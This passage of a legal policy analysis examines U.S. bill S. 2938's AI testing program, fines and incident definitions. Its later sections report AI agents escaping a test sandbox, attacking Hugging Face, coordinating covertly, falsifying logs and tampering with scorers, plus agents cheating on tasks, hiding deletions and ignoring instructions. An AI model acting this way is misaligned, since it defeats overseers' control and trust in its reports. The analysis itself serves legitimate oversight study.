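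In the SolarWinds breach, Russian intelligence got into many organizations through a software supplier. The foundation accurately describes it as a compromise of the "business networks" of the Department of Energy and the NNSA. The department said in its *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) that the malware had not affected essential national security functions, though the investigation was ongoing.

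The Kansas City claim has the weakest support. A department spokesman confirmed that hackers had breached the NNSA's network through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). The House Homeland Security Committee's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025) lists the department among more than 400 victims of that campaign, which it attributes to three groups associated with China. Neither mentions the Kansas City plant. An anonymous source named it in a CSO Online report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, which dates the intrusion to August. The department said at the time that the attack had reached "a very small number of systems".

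The foundation could have made a better case by citing the inspector general's recent reports. In fiscal year 2024, the department closed only 19 of 63 earlier cybersecurity recommendations, while the inspector general issued 79 new ones. At one location, inspectors found 660 vulnerabilities of medium or higher risk from missing updates on 17 of the 18 servers they tested. A year earlier, they had found about 510 there on 10 of 15 servers.

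The inspector general's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reported 33 more findings, 13 of them repeats. It attributed weak access controls partly to managers who had not addressed the risks of unnecessary system access. This is concerning because the department might have to keep model weights from its own staff. The inspector general also warned in December 2025 that the department lacked an overall framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk.

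These yearly reviews cover unclassified systems, and their reports do not name the vulnerable sites, so they do not show how well the weapons laboratories would guard a model on a classified network. Classified networks seem much harder to hack. In November 2026, hackers got into an Air Force cloud system (SecurityWeek, *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System*, 2026) and an unclassified intelligence system (DiMolfetta, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, 2026). Both articles reported that classified systems were unaffected.

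Classified information can also leak through the people who work with it. In August 2025 the contractor that runs the Kansas City plant settled a case about disclosing classified information to staff who lacked clearance or had no need to see it, according to the Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025). In October 2026 the department listed another enforcement case, over classified information violations at a laboratory belonging to its Nevada nuclear sites.

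### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

An obvious reply to the foundation is that the weapons laboratories already protect nuclear secrets, and at least one AI company has trusted them with its models. The National Nuclear Security Administration announced in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) that OpenAI's latest o-series reasoning models were running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year, and researchers at all three weapons laboratories share it.

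The announcement does not mention weights, but OpenAI must have supplied them in some form, because a model can run on Venado's chips only if its weights are in the machine's memory. This is good evidence that a laboratory can host a company's model on terms the company accepts. It is weaker evidence that the bill's program would work, because OpenAI chose which models to supply and could negotiate the conditions. Under S. 2938, the Secretary could demand an unreleased model from a company that did not trust the arrangements.

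*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports both sides. It notes that classified nuclear weapons systems sit on closed networks with no outside connection, which makes them harder to attack but not immune. But much of the surrounding research, and often work on AI models, happens on less restricted systems. CSIS also warns that if someone tried to steal a company's model from a weapons laboratory, the government might mistake this for spying on nuclear systems and retaliate more strongly than it would for ordinary commercial theft.

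The comparison also depends on how well the companies guard their own weights. Security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, which relays a *Financial Times* report. Level 3 should stop criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had not had access to its internal systems, though it conceded in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover the most sophisticated state attacks. A classified laboratory already isolates systems from outside networks and restricts employees' access, the two measures that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, recommended, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns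 Over China-Backed Hackers*.

Even so, a second copy adds risk however secure the laboratory is, because the developer still has the first. Suppose that in a given year thieves have a 10 percent chance of stealing a model from its developer and, independently, a 2 percent chance of stealing it from a laboratory. The chance of at least one theft is then 11.8 percent (1 − 0.90 × 0.98). If the laboratory's risk were also 10 percent, the chance would be 19 percent. The foundation is right that sharing weights creates a new way to steal them, but on a well-run classified network the added risk could be small compared with the existing risk.

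The bill does not guarantee such a network. It calls for classified testing, so the weights would probably be on a classified system during the tests. It has no similar requirement for the training data and technical documents that developers submit on request, so those could end up on the unclassified systems that the inspector general has repeatedly criticized.

### Testing without moving the weights

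The department could get much of the same evidence while the weights stayed with the developer. The simplest way is to give testers more remote access than customers get. The developer would turn off the model's safeguards, let testers retrain a copy on the developer's computers and show them the model's internal calculations. This is cheap and quick to set up, but the developer could record the testers' questions. Testers therefore couldn't ask classified questions, and the developer could train its next model to do well on the test.

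Government testers could instead take their questions to the developer's premises and use machines disconnected from the company's network. The weights would stay in the building, and the company's staff would not have to see the questions. For classified tests, the department would first have to approve the room and equipment, and someone would have to wipe or destroy the storage afterward. Doing this for every developer would be slow, though a developer with frequent releases could reuse the room.

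A third possibility is a sealed machine at a national laboratory. The developer would load the model's weights in encrypted form, and the chips would decrypt them only internally, using a key that the developer could withdraw. Testers could submit questions and read the results but not copy the model, and anyone who stole the stored file would get only scrambled data. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and testers would find it harder to retrain the model or examine its calculations unless the developer had allowed for that in advance.

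The bill permits all of these methods if the Secretary agrees to them. Section 4 does not require the Secretary to request weights, and "participate" is broad enough to include hosting testers or setting up a machine. But a developer could not easily insist on one of these methods. It could argue that a copy of the weights is not "necessary" when a test on its own premises would produce the same evidence. The Secretary would answer that Congress listed weights by name, and a judge would probably be reluctant to question the Secretary's judgment about what a classified test requires.

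The bill also makes the riskiest method, taking a copy of the weights, the easiest to enforce. It gives the Secretary explicit power to demand the weights but not to send testers to a developer's premises, so the Secretary would have a stronger legal basis for demanding the weights if a developer resisted. Congress could fix this with a short amendment that allowed testing on the developer's premises and let the Secretary take a copy of the weights only after explaining in writing why no safer method would work.

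## The bar on deployment and the daily fine

Under Section 4(b) of the U.S. Senate text, only a person "in compliance with subsection (a)" may deploy an advanced AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Subsection (a) requires developers to participate in the program and to supply the materials the Secretary of Energy requests. A developer that does both may deploy its system.

The test applies to the developer, not to each system. If a company sells three advanced systems and refuses a request about a fourth, unreleased one, it is out of compliance with subsection (a), so on a literal reading it may not deploy any of the four. In a dispute over one model's weights, this would give the Secretary much more leverage than the fine alone.

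### No system has to pass

S. 2938 would not require a system to pass its tests before release. The program would test a system and give its developer a report on the risks it found, along with "recommended" ways to contain them. The developer could reject every recommendation and release the system immediately. The Secretary would have no power to approve a release, forbid one because of a bad result, or order a system off the market.

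Several press accounts wrongly said or implied that a model would need approval or have to pass a test before deployment. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* wrote that developers would submit information "for testing and approval before deployment". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* referred to "pre-market approvals", and Nextgov referred to government clearance and said a model would have to meet "required safety criteria". The mistake is easy to make. Axios, which had the story first, correctly reported that developers could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements. PYMNTS cited Axios but changed the requirements to "criteria the program would establish", which sounds like a test that a model can fail.

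The announcement from Senator Hawley's office slightly overstated the rule by saying developers would have to submit product information before deploying their technology. The bill's text requires them to submit materials only on request. A developer in the program that had received no request about its newest model could probably release it without telling the department, unless the requirement to "participate" includes giving notice.

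Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Reason, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill creates no formal veto, but it could work like one in practice. The Secretary decides what to request, and the bill does not define participation. A Secretary who wanted to stop a release could keep asking for more material and treat each incomplete answer as a violation. The developer could release the system anyway and defend itself in court, but its lawyers would probably advise it to wait.

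In a commentary on the bill in *Review*, Coyle (2025) similarly concluded that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but that the duty to provide information and the penalty together amount to a "de facto regulatory scheme". Coyle also warned that nothing in the bill prohibits the department from regulating. This point is weaker, because a federal agency needs authority from Congress to make binding rules. The only rule the bill mentions is a new definition of an advanced system, which Congress would have to approve.

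A recent OpenAI decision shows how much the bill would leave to companies. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported.

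These are close to the behaviors the program would look for. Yet if S. 2938 had been law, OpenAI could have released the model in October as planned, as long as it had joined the program and answered any requests. GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet OpenAI's own standard, which the company can lower, and a competitor with a lower standard could have released a similar model.

The bill might still have made some difference. Federal testers could have examined the model and reported the problems to Congress, whether or not OpenAI disclosed them. A written federal warning would also put some pressure on a developer, since it would be awkward to explain in a lawsuit if the system later caused the harm the testers had predicted. But a company willing to take that risk could still deploy the system.

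### What counts as deploying

The bill defines "deploy" as a covered developer's action to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" an advanced system "outside the custody of the developer". This expressly includes releasing an open-source system, so a developer that posts a system's weights online for anyone to download is deploying it, even if the download is free. Other people who repost the weights are generally not deploying the system, because only a covered developer can "deploy" and passing on a copy does not make someone a developer.

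The lack of a pass mark matters more for downloadable weights than for a hosted service. If testers find a serious danger in a hosted model, the developer can still add safeguards or switch it off. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, the department's recommendations can have very little effect on the copies.

The words "outside the custody of the developer" are ambiguous for hosted models. When someone uses ChatGPT, the model stays on computers that OpenAI owns or rents, and only the questions and answers travel. If the phrase describes the system, OpenAI has not deployed anything, and the bar applies only to developers that hand over copies. The phrase could also describe the people who get access, in which case every chatbot with outside users counts as deployed. This second reading is much stronger, because the definition lists providing access separately from releasing and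 selling, and the first reading would exempt the main way companies sell their largest models. But a company facing a large fine would argue for the first reading, and Congress could prevent that by referring to access for anyone other than the developer's own staff.

Giving a single corporate customer an early version would also count as deployment, because the bill has no minimum number of users and no exception for trials. It is less clear whether the bill's bar covers giving access to outside safety testers. The bar applies only to deployment "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a developer could argue that a safety test is not commercial use. The bill should settle this with an exception for safety testing, because a developer in a dispute with the department should still be able to let outsiders look for dangers.

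The bill does not exempt systems already on the market. A company that sold access to a model before the law took effect would be providing access again each day it kept the service running, so it would have to comply or shut the service down. A developer that had already published a model's weights would probably not be penalized for the release itself, since courts generally presume that a new law does not penalize past acts. Keeping the weights available for download would be riskier, because each new download arguably provides access again.

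A developer would not have to wait for the department to finish its tests before releasing a system. The bar depends on whether the developer is in compliance, and a developer that has supplied everything requested can be in compliance on the first day of a three-month test. The Secretary would seem to have a weak case for arguing that a release during testing ends the developer's participation, because the testers can continue with the same system and the developer can keep cooperating.

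In this respect the bill is less demanding than the administration, which requests up to 30 days of early access for its voluntary cyber testing. There is good reason to avoid an open-ended wait, since a slow or understaffed department could block releases simply by not finishing its tests. Congress could instead set a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, after which a developer could release its system even if the tests were incomplete. The government would then usually have some evidence about a model before its public release.

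### The first 90 days

Section 4 has no effective date, so its duties would apply as soon as the bill became law. But the Secretary would have up to 90 days to set up the program. During that time, developers would be required to participate in a program that might not exist yet.

A literal reading would make every company selling an advanced system a violator from the first day. If the Secretary took all 90 days to open the program, each company would owe at least $90 million, even if it was willing to cooperate. A court would almost certainly reject that result, since judges avoid readings that punish people for failing to do the impossible. The natural solution is to treat the duty to participate as starting when the program opens.

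The duty to supply materials is less clear. The Secretary of Energy could send requests on the first day, before the program exists, perhaps arguing that the department needs a model's technical details to design the tests. A developer might answer that nothing can be "necessary to carry out the program" until there is a program. The Secretary has the better argument if the request concerns preparation, but a demand for weights would be hard to justify before the department has anywhere to test them.

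The same problem would return if the department missed its deadline. It would also return if the program expired after seven years, because the bill sets no end date for the duties, the bar on deployment or the fine. Here too, a court would probably hold that nobody can violate a duty to join a program that has closed. Congress could settle the matter more simply by stating that Section 4 applies from the day the Secretary announces that the program is open until the day it closes.

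### Training and internal use

A developer can train a system and use it inside the company without deploying it, because the system never leaves the developer's custody. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticized the bill for this. MIRI is a nonprofit that works on the danger of human extinction from AI. The post, written in a personal capacity, otherwise strongly supported the bill. It argued that unless companies have to disclose what they are building, the government cannot be confident that it knows until they release it. It added that a superintelligent system would threaten everyone even before its developer began using it internally. It therefore called for disclosure before training and before internal use.

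An AI model need not be superintelligent to pose risks before deployment. A company's staff may give a new model access to the internet, the company's code and the tools for building its successor months before any customer can use it. NPR reported that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites without authorization. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. S. 2938's bar on deployment would not have required the pause and would not prevent OpenAI from resuming training at any time.

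However, the bill's other duties apply before deployment. A person can become a covered developer by "taking steps to initiate a training run", and every covered developer must participate in the program and answer the Secretary's requests. The fine applies to a violation of those duties even if the developer never releases anything. So the Secretary could ask a laboratory about a model that only its employees use, or for the weights of a model it has shelved. The Secretary could probably also send each laboratory a standing request to report any planned training run above 10^26 operations and any internal use of the resulting model. That would provide much of what the MIRI post called for without changing the bill.

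A laboratory might object that a model it built only for its own researchers is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", a phrase that also limits who counts as a developer. This objection would rarely help a large company. The models it sells already make it a covered developer, so it must answer any request the program needs to make. The objection would be stronger for a new laboratory that had sold nothing and planned to use its first large model only internally.

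The reply to MIRI therefore works only if the Secretary uses the power to request information. The proposal in MIRI's post would require every laboratory to report, whoever ran the department. Under the bill as written, a Secretary who wanted to leave the industry alone could never ask about internal systems, and laboratories would have no duty to volunteer anything. The power to make requests also provides only information. If a laboratory reported that it was about to give an alarming model control of its research computers, the bill would let the department examine the model and warn Congress, but not stop the laboratory. MIRI's post acknowledged the more general limit that the bill "does not, by itself, prevent" the premature development of superintelligence.

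### A civil or a criminal fine

Section 4(c) provides that anyone who violates the duties or the bar "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation". The one-sentence provision sets no maximum fine, names no official to enforce it, and does not provide for a hearing. It also does not specify whether the violator must have known about the violation.

The bill does not make clear whether the fine is civil or criminal. Criminal statutes often use the words "shall be fined", while most modern statutes that create a civil fine call it a "civil penalty". But the bill provides for no prison term and never uses words such as "offense" or "knowingly". Federal law classes a crime that carries no prison term as an infraction, the lowest grade of offense. It would be odd for Congress to attach a minimum fine of $1 million a day to an infraction, so the fine seems more likely to be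 civil.

If the fine is civil, existing law covers some of what the Act leaves out. Under the U.S. Code's *Mode of recovery*, the government may recover a civil fine through a civil lawsuit when Congress hasn't specified how to collect it. Federal district courts hear such cases, either where the penalty arises or where the defendant is found, according to *Imparting Or Conveying False Information (Bomb Hoax)*, a page from an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors. The Justice Department normally represents the government in court, so the Secretary of Energy would have to persuade it to sue.

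The government would usually have five years to sue for the fine. Under the U.S. Code's *Time For Commencing Proceedings*, that limit applies if the offender or its property "is found within the United States" during the period, so that the government can serve it with the lawsuit. A Chinese laboratory with no American presence therefore might not escape a fine just by waiting five years, although the government would still have trouble collecting it.

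Congress often writes penalties more carefully. A law on false claims against the government, for example, makes the Attorney General responsible for enforcing its penalties in court. The U.S. Code's *Collection of civil penalties and assessments* shows that the law also provides for an earlier hearing and judicial review, and that the defendant cannot reopen issues from those proceedings when the government sues to collect. S. 2938 has no such process. The department could not impose a fine itself, and a developer could dispute everything in court. This protects developers from a hasty or hostile Secretary, but it also slows enforcement and leaves it to the Justice Department, which could decline to sue if the president opposed the program. States and private citizens could not step in, because the bill gives them no right to sue.

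The choice between civil and criminal matters most for honest mistakes. Because the definition is unclear, the developer whose training exceeds the threshold only if generating practice answers counts might decide in good faith that the bill does not apply and release its model. A court might then disagree 90 days later. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts also usually require proof that the defendant knew the facts that made its conduct illegal, even where the statute does not mention knowledge. In a civil case, the government would only have to show that a violation was more likely than not, and good faith would often be no defense. The developer could owe $90 million for the 90 days.

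The bill does not suspend the daily fine while a court considers a developer's challenge to a request. If a developer refused to hand over its weights and lost after two years of litigation, the minimum fine would be $730 million. Congress could fix this by stopping the fine from accumulating while a developer pursued a reasonable challenge, or by letting the court waive the minimum for mistakes made in good faith.

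### What a violation would cost

The minimum daily fine would be trivial for one company and ruinous for another. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September 30, 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $185 million a day, so the minimum fine would take about 0.5 percent of its revenue. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the minimum fine for about 400 years.

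When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, the fine was much larger relative to Anthropic's revenue. That revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $15 million a day, so the minimum fine of $1 million a day was 6.6 percent of it. That share has fallen by more than nine-tenths in a year because the bill sets the minimum in dollars while revenue has grown. Biometric Update wrote that the fine was high enough "to bite even the sector's largest companies" and to stop them from treating fines as a business expense. That was a reasonable view in 2025, but the minimum alone would no longer be high enough.

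The fines would be much harder for a startup to absorb. At the rental prices used earlier, training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so 70 days of fines would equal the cost of the run. A startup with no revenue would have little choice but to comply or stay below the threshold.

A large developer could even save money by refusing. Suppose a company values the secrecy of its best unreleased model at $50 billion and believes that giving the department a copy would add two percentage points to the risk of theft. Its expected loss from complying is $1 billion, while a year of fines at the minimum costs $365 million. Refusing for a year would be cheaper unless the company expected a court to impose more than about $2.7 million a day. This calculation probably exaggerates the temptation, because few companies with shareholders and government contracts would want to break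 a federal law openly for a year.

The fine is harder to dismiss because it has no maximum, so a court could impose far more than the minimum of $1 million a day on a company that deliberately defied the law. The main limit would be the Constitution's ban on excessive fines. But the bill gives judges no guidance on when to exceed the minimum, including whether to consider factors such as the company's size or the system's danger, so neither the company nor the government could predict the amount.

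The bill also leaves unclear how to count violations. A developer that sells access without joining the program breaks both the duty to participate and the bar on deployment, and the government might ask for $2 million a day for the two violations. The penalty sentence uses the singular "the violation", which slightly favors a single daily fine.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, it is hard to decide when the violation ends. A developer that publishes a model without joining the program breaches its duty to participate until it joins. But the release happens once, so a developer that published on Monday and joined on Friday might owe a minimum of only about $5 million, although copies would circulate indefinitely. The government could argue that the unlawful deployment continues for as long as the developer offers the file, but even then the violation would end when the developer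 took the file down.

State laws set lower penalties. California's SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, allows at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The minimum fine for a single day under S. 2938 would equal California's maximum per violation. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would deter the largest developers better than any of these fixed amounts, and it would be less likely to bankrupt a small company over a mistake.

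## What counts as loss of control, scheming and other adverse incidents

A developer could comply with S. 2938 no matter how badly its system behaved in the tests, but the results would affect what Congress learned. The program would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which the bill defines as incidents that involve a loss-of-control scenario, a risk of weaponization, a threat to critical infrastructure, a significant erosion of certain social goods, scheming behavior, or an attempt at any of these. The bill defines loss of control and scheming separately.

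### Weapons, infrastructure and social harm

The weaponization branch covers three kinds of adversary. The first is foreign adversaries, which the Commerce Department lists in its regulations. That list has included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The second is foreign terrorist organizations, such as al-Qaeda, which the Secretary of State designates. The third, "another adversary of the United States Government", has no list or definition. It would plausibly cover a domestic terrorist group or a criminal gang that hacks federal agencies, but the Secretary of Energy would have to decide who else it covers.

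If a terrorist group used a model to help design a chemical weapon, that would clearly be weaponization. But the bill requires only a "risk" of weaponization, and a hostile army could find some use for almost any capable model, even one that is only good at translation. Read literally, this part of the definition would cover every advanced system. Testers would have to decide how much a model must add to what an adversary can already do before it counts as a weaponization risk.

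The bill takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2001 law. The definition covers systems and assets, such as the power grid, that are so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Because the bill refers to a threat to "safety or reliability", this category of incident includes accidents as well as attacks. It would include an AI agent that misread a sensor and cut off a city's water, and a model that worked out how to black out a region.

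The social-harm branch requires "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The "and" is a problem because, read literally, it requires one incident to damage all three. A dominant hiring system might do that if it blacklisted people for their political views, shut out rival recruiters and held down wages. On that reading, a police tool that tracked everyone at a protest would not count, however badly it damaged civil liberties, because it would not affect competition or labor markets.

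The drafters probably meant that any one of the three would be enough. Courts sometimes read "and" that way, and the bill's opening statement treats the three as separate concerns. But the drafters wrote "or" in the weaponization and infrastructure branches, so a court could also conclude that they chose "and" deliberately. Changing "and" to "or" would remove the ambiguity, but "incident" would still fit this branch badly, since labor markets usually erode through thousands of separate business decisions.

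### Seven kinds of loss of control

The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario has seven branches, and an AI system needs to fit only one of them.

| What the system does | Plain example |
|---|---|
| Acts contrary to its instructions or programming | A company tells a coding agent to leave a database alone, and the agent deletes it |
| Deviates from established rules | A customer-service bot with a $100 limit on refunds pays out $150 |
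| Changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorization | An agent edits the file that lists which websites it may visit |
| Operates beyond its intended scope | An assistant that should only summarize emails starts answering them |
| Pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend | An agent that should repair a program rewrites the checks so that the broken program passes |
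| Subverts oversight or shutdown | An agent switches off the software that records its actions |
| Otherwise behaves unpredictably and harms humanity | A system that runs a laboratory releases a dangerous virus for reasons nobody foresaw |

The database example is based on a real case. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, mentions a coding system that wiped a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.

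The last of the seven branches requires harm to humanity, but the other six require no harm, so ordinary bugs can fit them. If an operator tells a chatbot to answer in 100 words and it writes 120, it has acted contrary to its instructions, which would count as a loss-of-control scenario under the bill.

It would be a weak objection for a developer to say that the word "otherwise" in the last branch implies that the first six also concern harmful behavior. Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and seldom the other way round. They also normally follow a law's own definition even when it departs from everyday usage, which weakens the developer's better objection that nobody would ordinarily call a long answer a loss of control.

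The loss-of-control definition can count a working safety feature as a loss of control. If a business that rents a model tells it to write malicious software, and the model refuses because its developer trained it to, the model has acted contrary to an operator's instruction. The bill doesn't specify whether the developer's or the operator's wishes prevail. Conversely, a model that helped a criminal operator might not fit the definition unless it broke its designers' rules, so the weaponization branch would have to cover that case.

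Other definitions of loss of control are narrower than the one in S. 2938, under which a single broken instruction is enough, even if the operator can fix the problem with one click. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as Stix and colleagues quote it, refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* requires "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues argue that the European definition could already cover a model that cheats on a test, while the international one probably covers nothing now on the market.

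### Scheming and attempts

The bill defines scheming as behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", such as hiding true capabilities and objectives or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. A model would be scheming if it deliberately failed a test of its hacking skills so that its developer would think it was safe to release.

The word "to" in the definition of scheming suggests that the behavior must aim at deception, so a model that confidently gives a wrong answer is not scheming. A sales bot that lies to customers on its operator's orders probably isn't either, because the customers are neither its designers nor its operators. The definitions of scheming and loss of control both include subverting oversight, and the bill does not specify whether an event that fits both counts once or twice.

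The attempt branch covers failed attempts, such as an agent that tries to switch off its monitor but lacks the password. These are worth counting because a more capable successor might find the password. The branch also seems to cover people's attempts, such as a terrorist group's failed effort to get a weapon design out of a model. Its wording fits some of the other branches poorly, though, because an accident can't be attempted and it is unclear what it would mean to attempt "a risk of weaponization".

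### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on July 21. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their usual refusals for the tests. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

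The test environment had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents (models that work on their own with software tools) got online starting on July 8 through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers. They found users' login credentials already exposed online, and between July 11 and 13 they used these and other weaknesses to take over parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

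OpenAI let two outside groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, examine about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

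Much of this fits the bill's definitions easily:

| What happened | Branch | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked another company's live systems | Operating beyond intended scope | Clear |
| They got around the controls that kept them off the internet | Deviating from rules | Clear |
| In the weeks before the attack, agents took administrator control of supporting software and changed its settings | Changing operating rules without authorization | Clear |
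| They worked on tricking the scorer instead of solving their tasks | Pursuing unintended goals | Strong |
| They falsified some entries in the records of their own actions | Subverting oversight | Strong |
| They tried to rewrite past records but never altered the master copy | Attempt | Clear |

It is less clear whether the agents acted contrary to their instructions. In the test, OpenAI told them to find ways to break into software, so the answer depends on the exact wording of their tasks.

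Whether the agents' conduct counts as scheming is the hardest question. They faked records, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would fail them for obvious cheating. If scheming always requires an aim to deceive people, most of this conduct falls outside the definition. But the bill lists attempts to subvert oversight as a form of scheming, and a developer relies on such records to oversee its agents, so faking them could qualify without that aim. The bill's grammar better supports the reading that requires an aim to deceive people. A few cases would qualify even then, such as an agent that proposed a malicious software change under a misleading description.

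No adversary took part, but the attack did show a risk of weaponization. OpenAI warns in its report that hostile groups may adopt collectives of autonomous hacking agents. Hugging Face probably isn't critical infrastructure, because the country could manage without it for a while. The attack also didn't harm humanity, so it would not fit the only part of the loss-of-control definition that requires harm.

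The episode began inside a test, which would have mattered under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced that bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Like S. 2938, it uses the term "loss-of-control scenario", but it excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion covered the whole episode, though the better answer is that the agents left the test when they broke into another company. S. 2938 has no such exclusion, and could hardly have one, since its program would observe most incidents during tests.

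The House bill is also narrower because its loss-of-control scenarios always involve an unintended goal, and its example of a system breaking an instruction is limited to critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings. It separately covers unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.

### Agents that cheat on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, measures much smaller failures. One of its tests gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. At the other extreme, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash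 in 62.8 percent. The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 percent, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be sampling error.

Gray Swan counts three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

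Under the text of S. 2938, almost every such run is a loss-of-control scenario. The agent that deleted the file went beyond the scope its operator intended. An agent that tampers with a scorer is pursuing a goal nobody intended, and arguably subverting oversight too. Two branches of the definition depend on what people intended, whether or not they wrote it down, so they can apply even when a developer blames a vague instruction. Gray Swan also uses the term broadly, filing the test under "Loss of control", which it classes as a catastrophic risk.

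Which branch of the loss-of-control definition applies can still depend on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. They cheated 33.0 percent of the time without a warning, and 8.5 percent of the time when the instructions listed the forbidden methods and said that cheating meant automatic failure. Under S. 2938, the unwarned models that cheated mostly exceeded their intended scope, while the warned ones also broke an explicit rule. If the program counted only broken instructions, the warning would seem to make the models worse, because models with no rule against cheating cannot break one. Counting every kind of loss of control would show the improvement.

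A count this broad would hide large differences between systems. If an office gave an agent 500 tasks a week, and the agent cheated on each with the same probability as in Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 4 times a week, and the chance of at least one incident would be 98 percent (1 − 0.992^500). Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat about 314 times, and at least one incident would be all but certain. Telling Congress that both systems were very likely to cause an adverse AI incident would be accurate but nearly useless. A better method of measuring likelihood would not help much if the definition of an incident were this broad.

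### Early warnings and false alarms

The best argument for a broad definition comes from OpenAI's account of the months before the attack on Hugging Face. In May, an agent in training could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. The note did no damage, but it would probably count as operating beyond the intended scope under S. 2938. Other agents that found notes began leaving their own, and these grew into a message board. After OpenAI restricted that channel in early July, agents found another way to pass messages and used it to coordinate the attack. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

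Experiments also suggest that small cheats can spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, since 34 percent of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. The experiments used agents that shared their work, which is relevant because companies increasingly use agents in teams, but they don't show that one agent cheating alone will lead to something worse.

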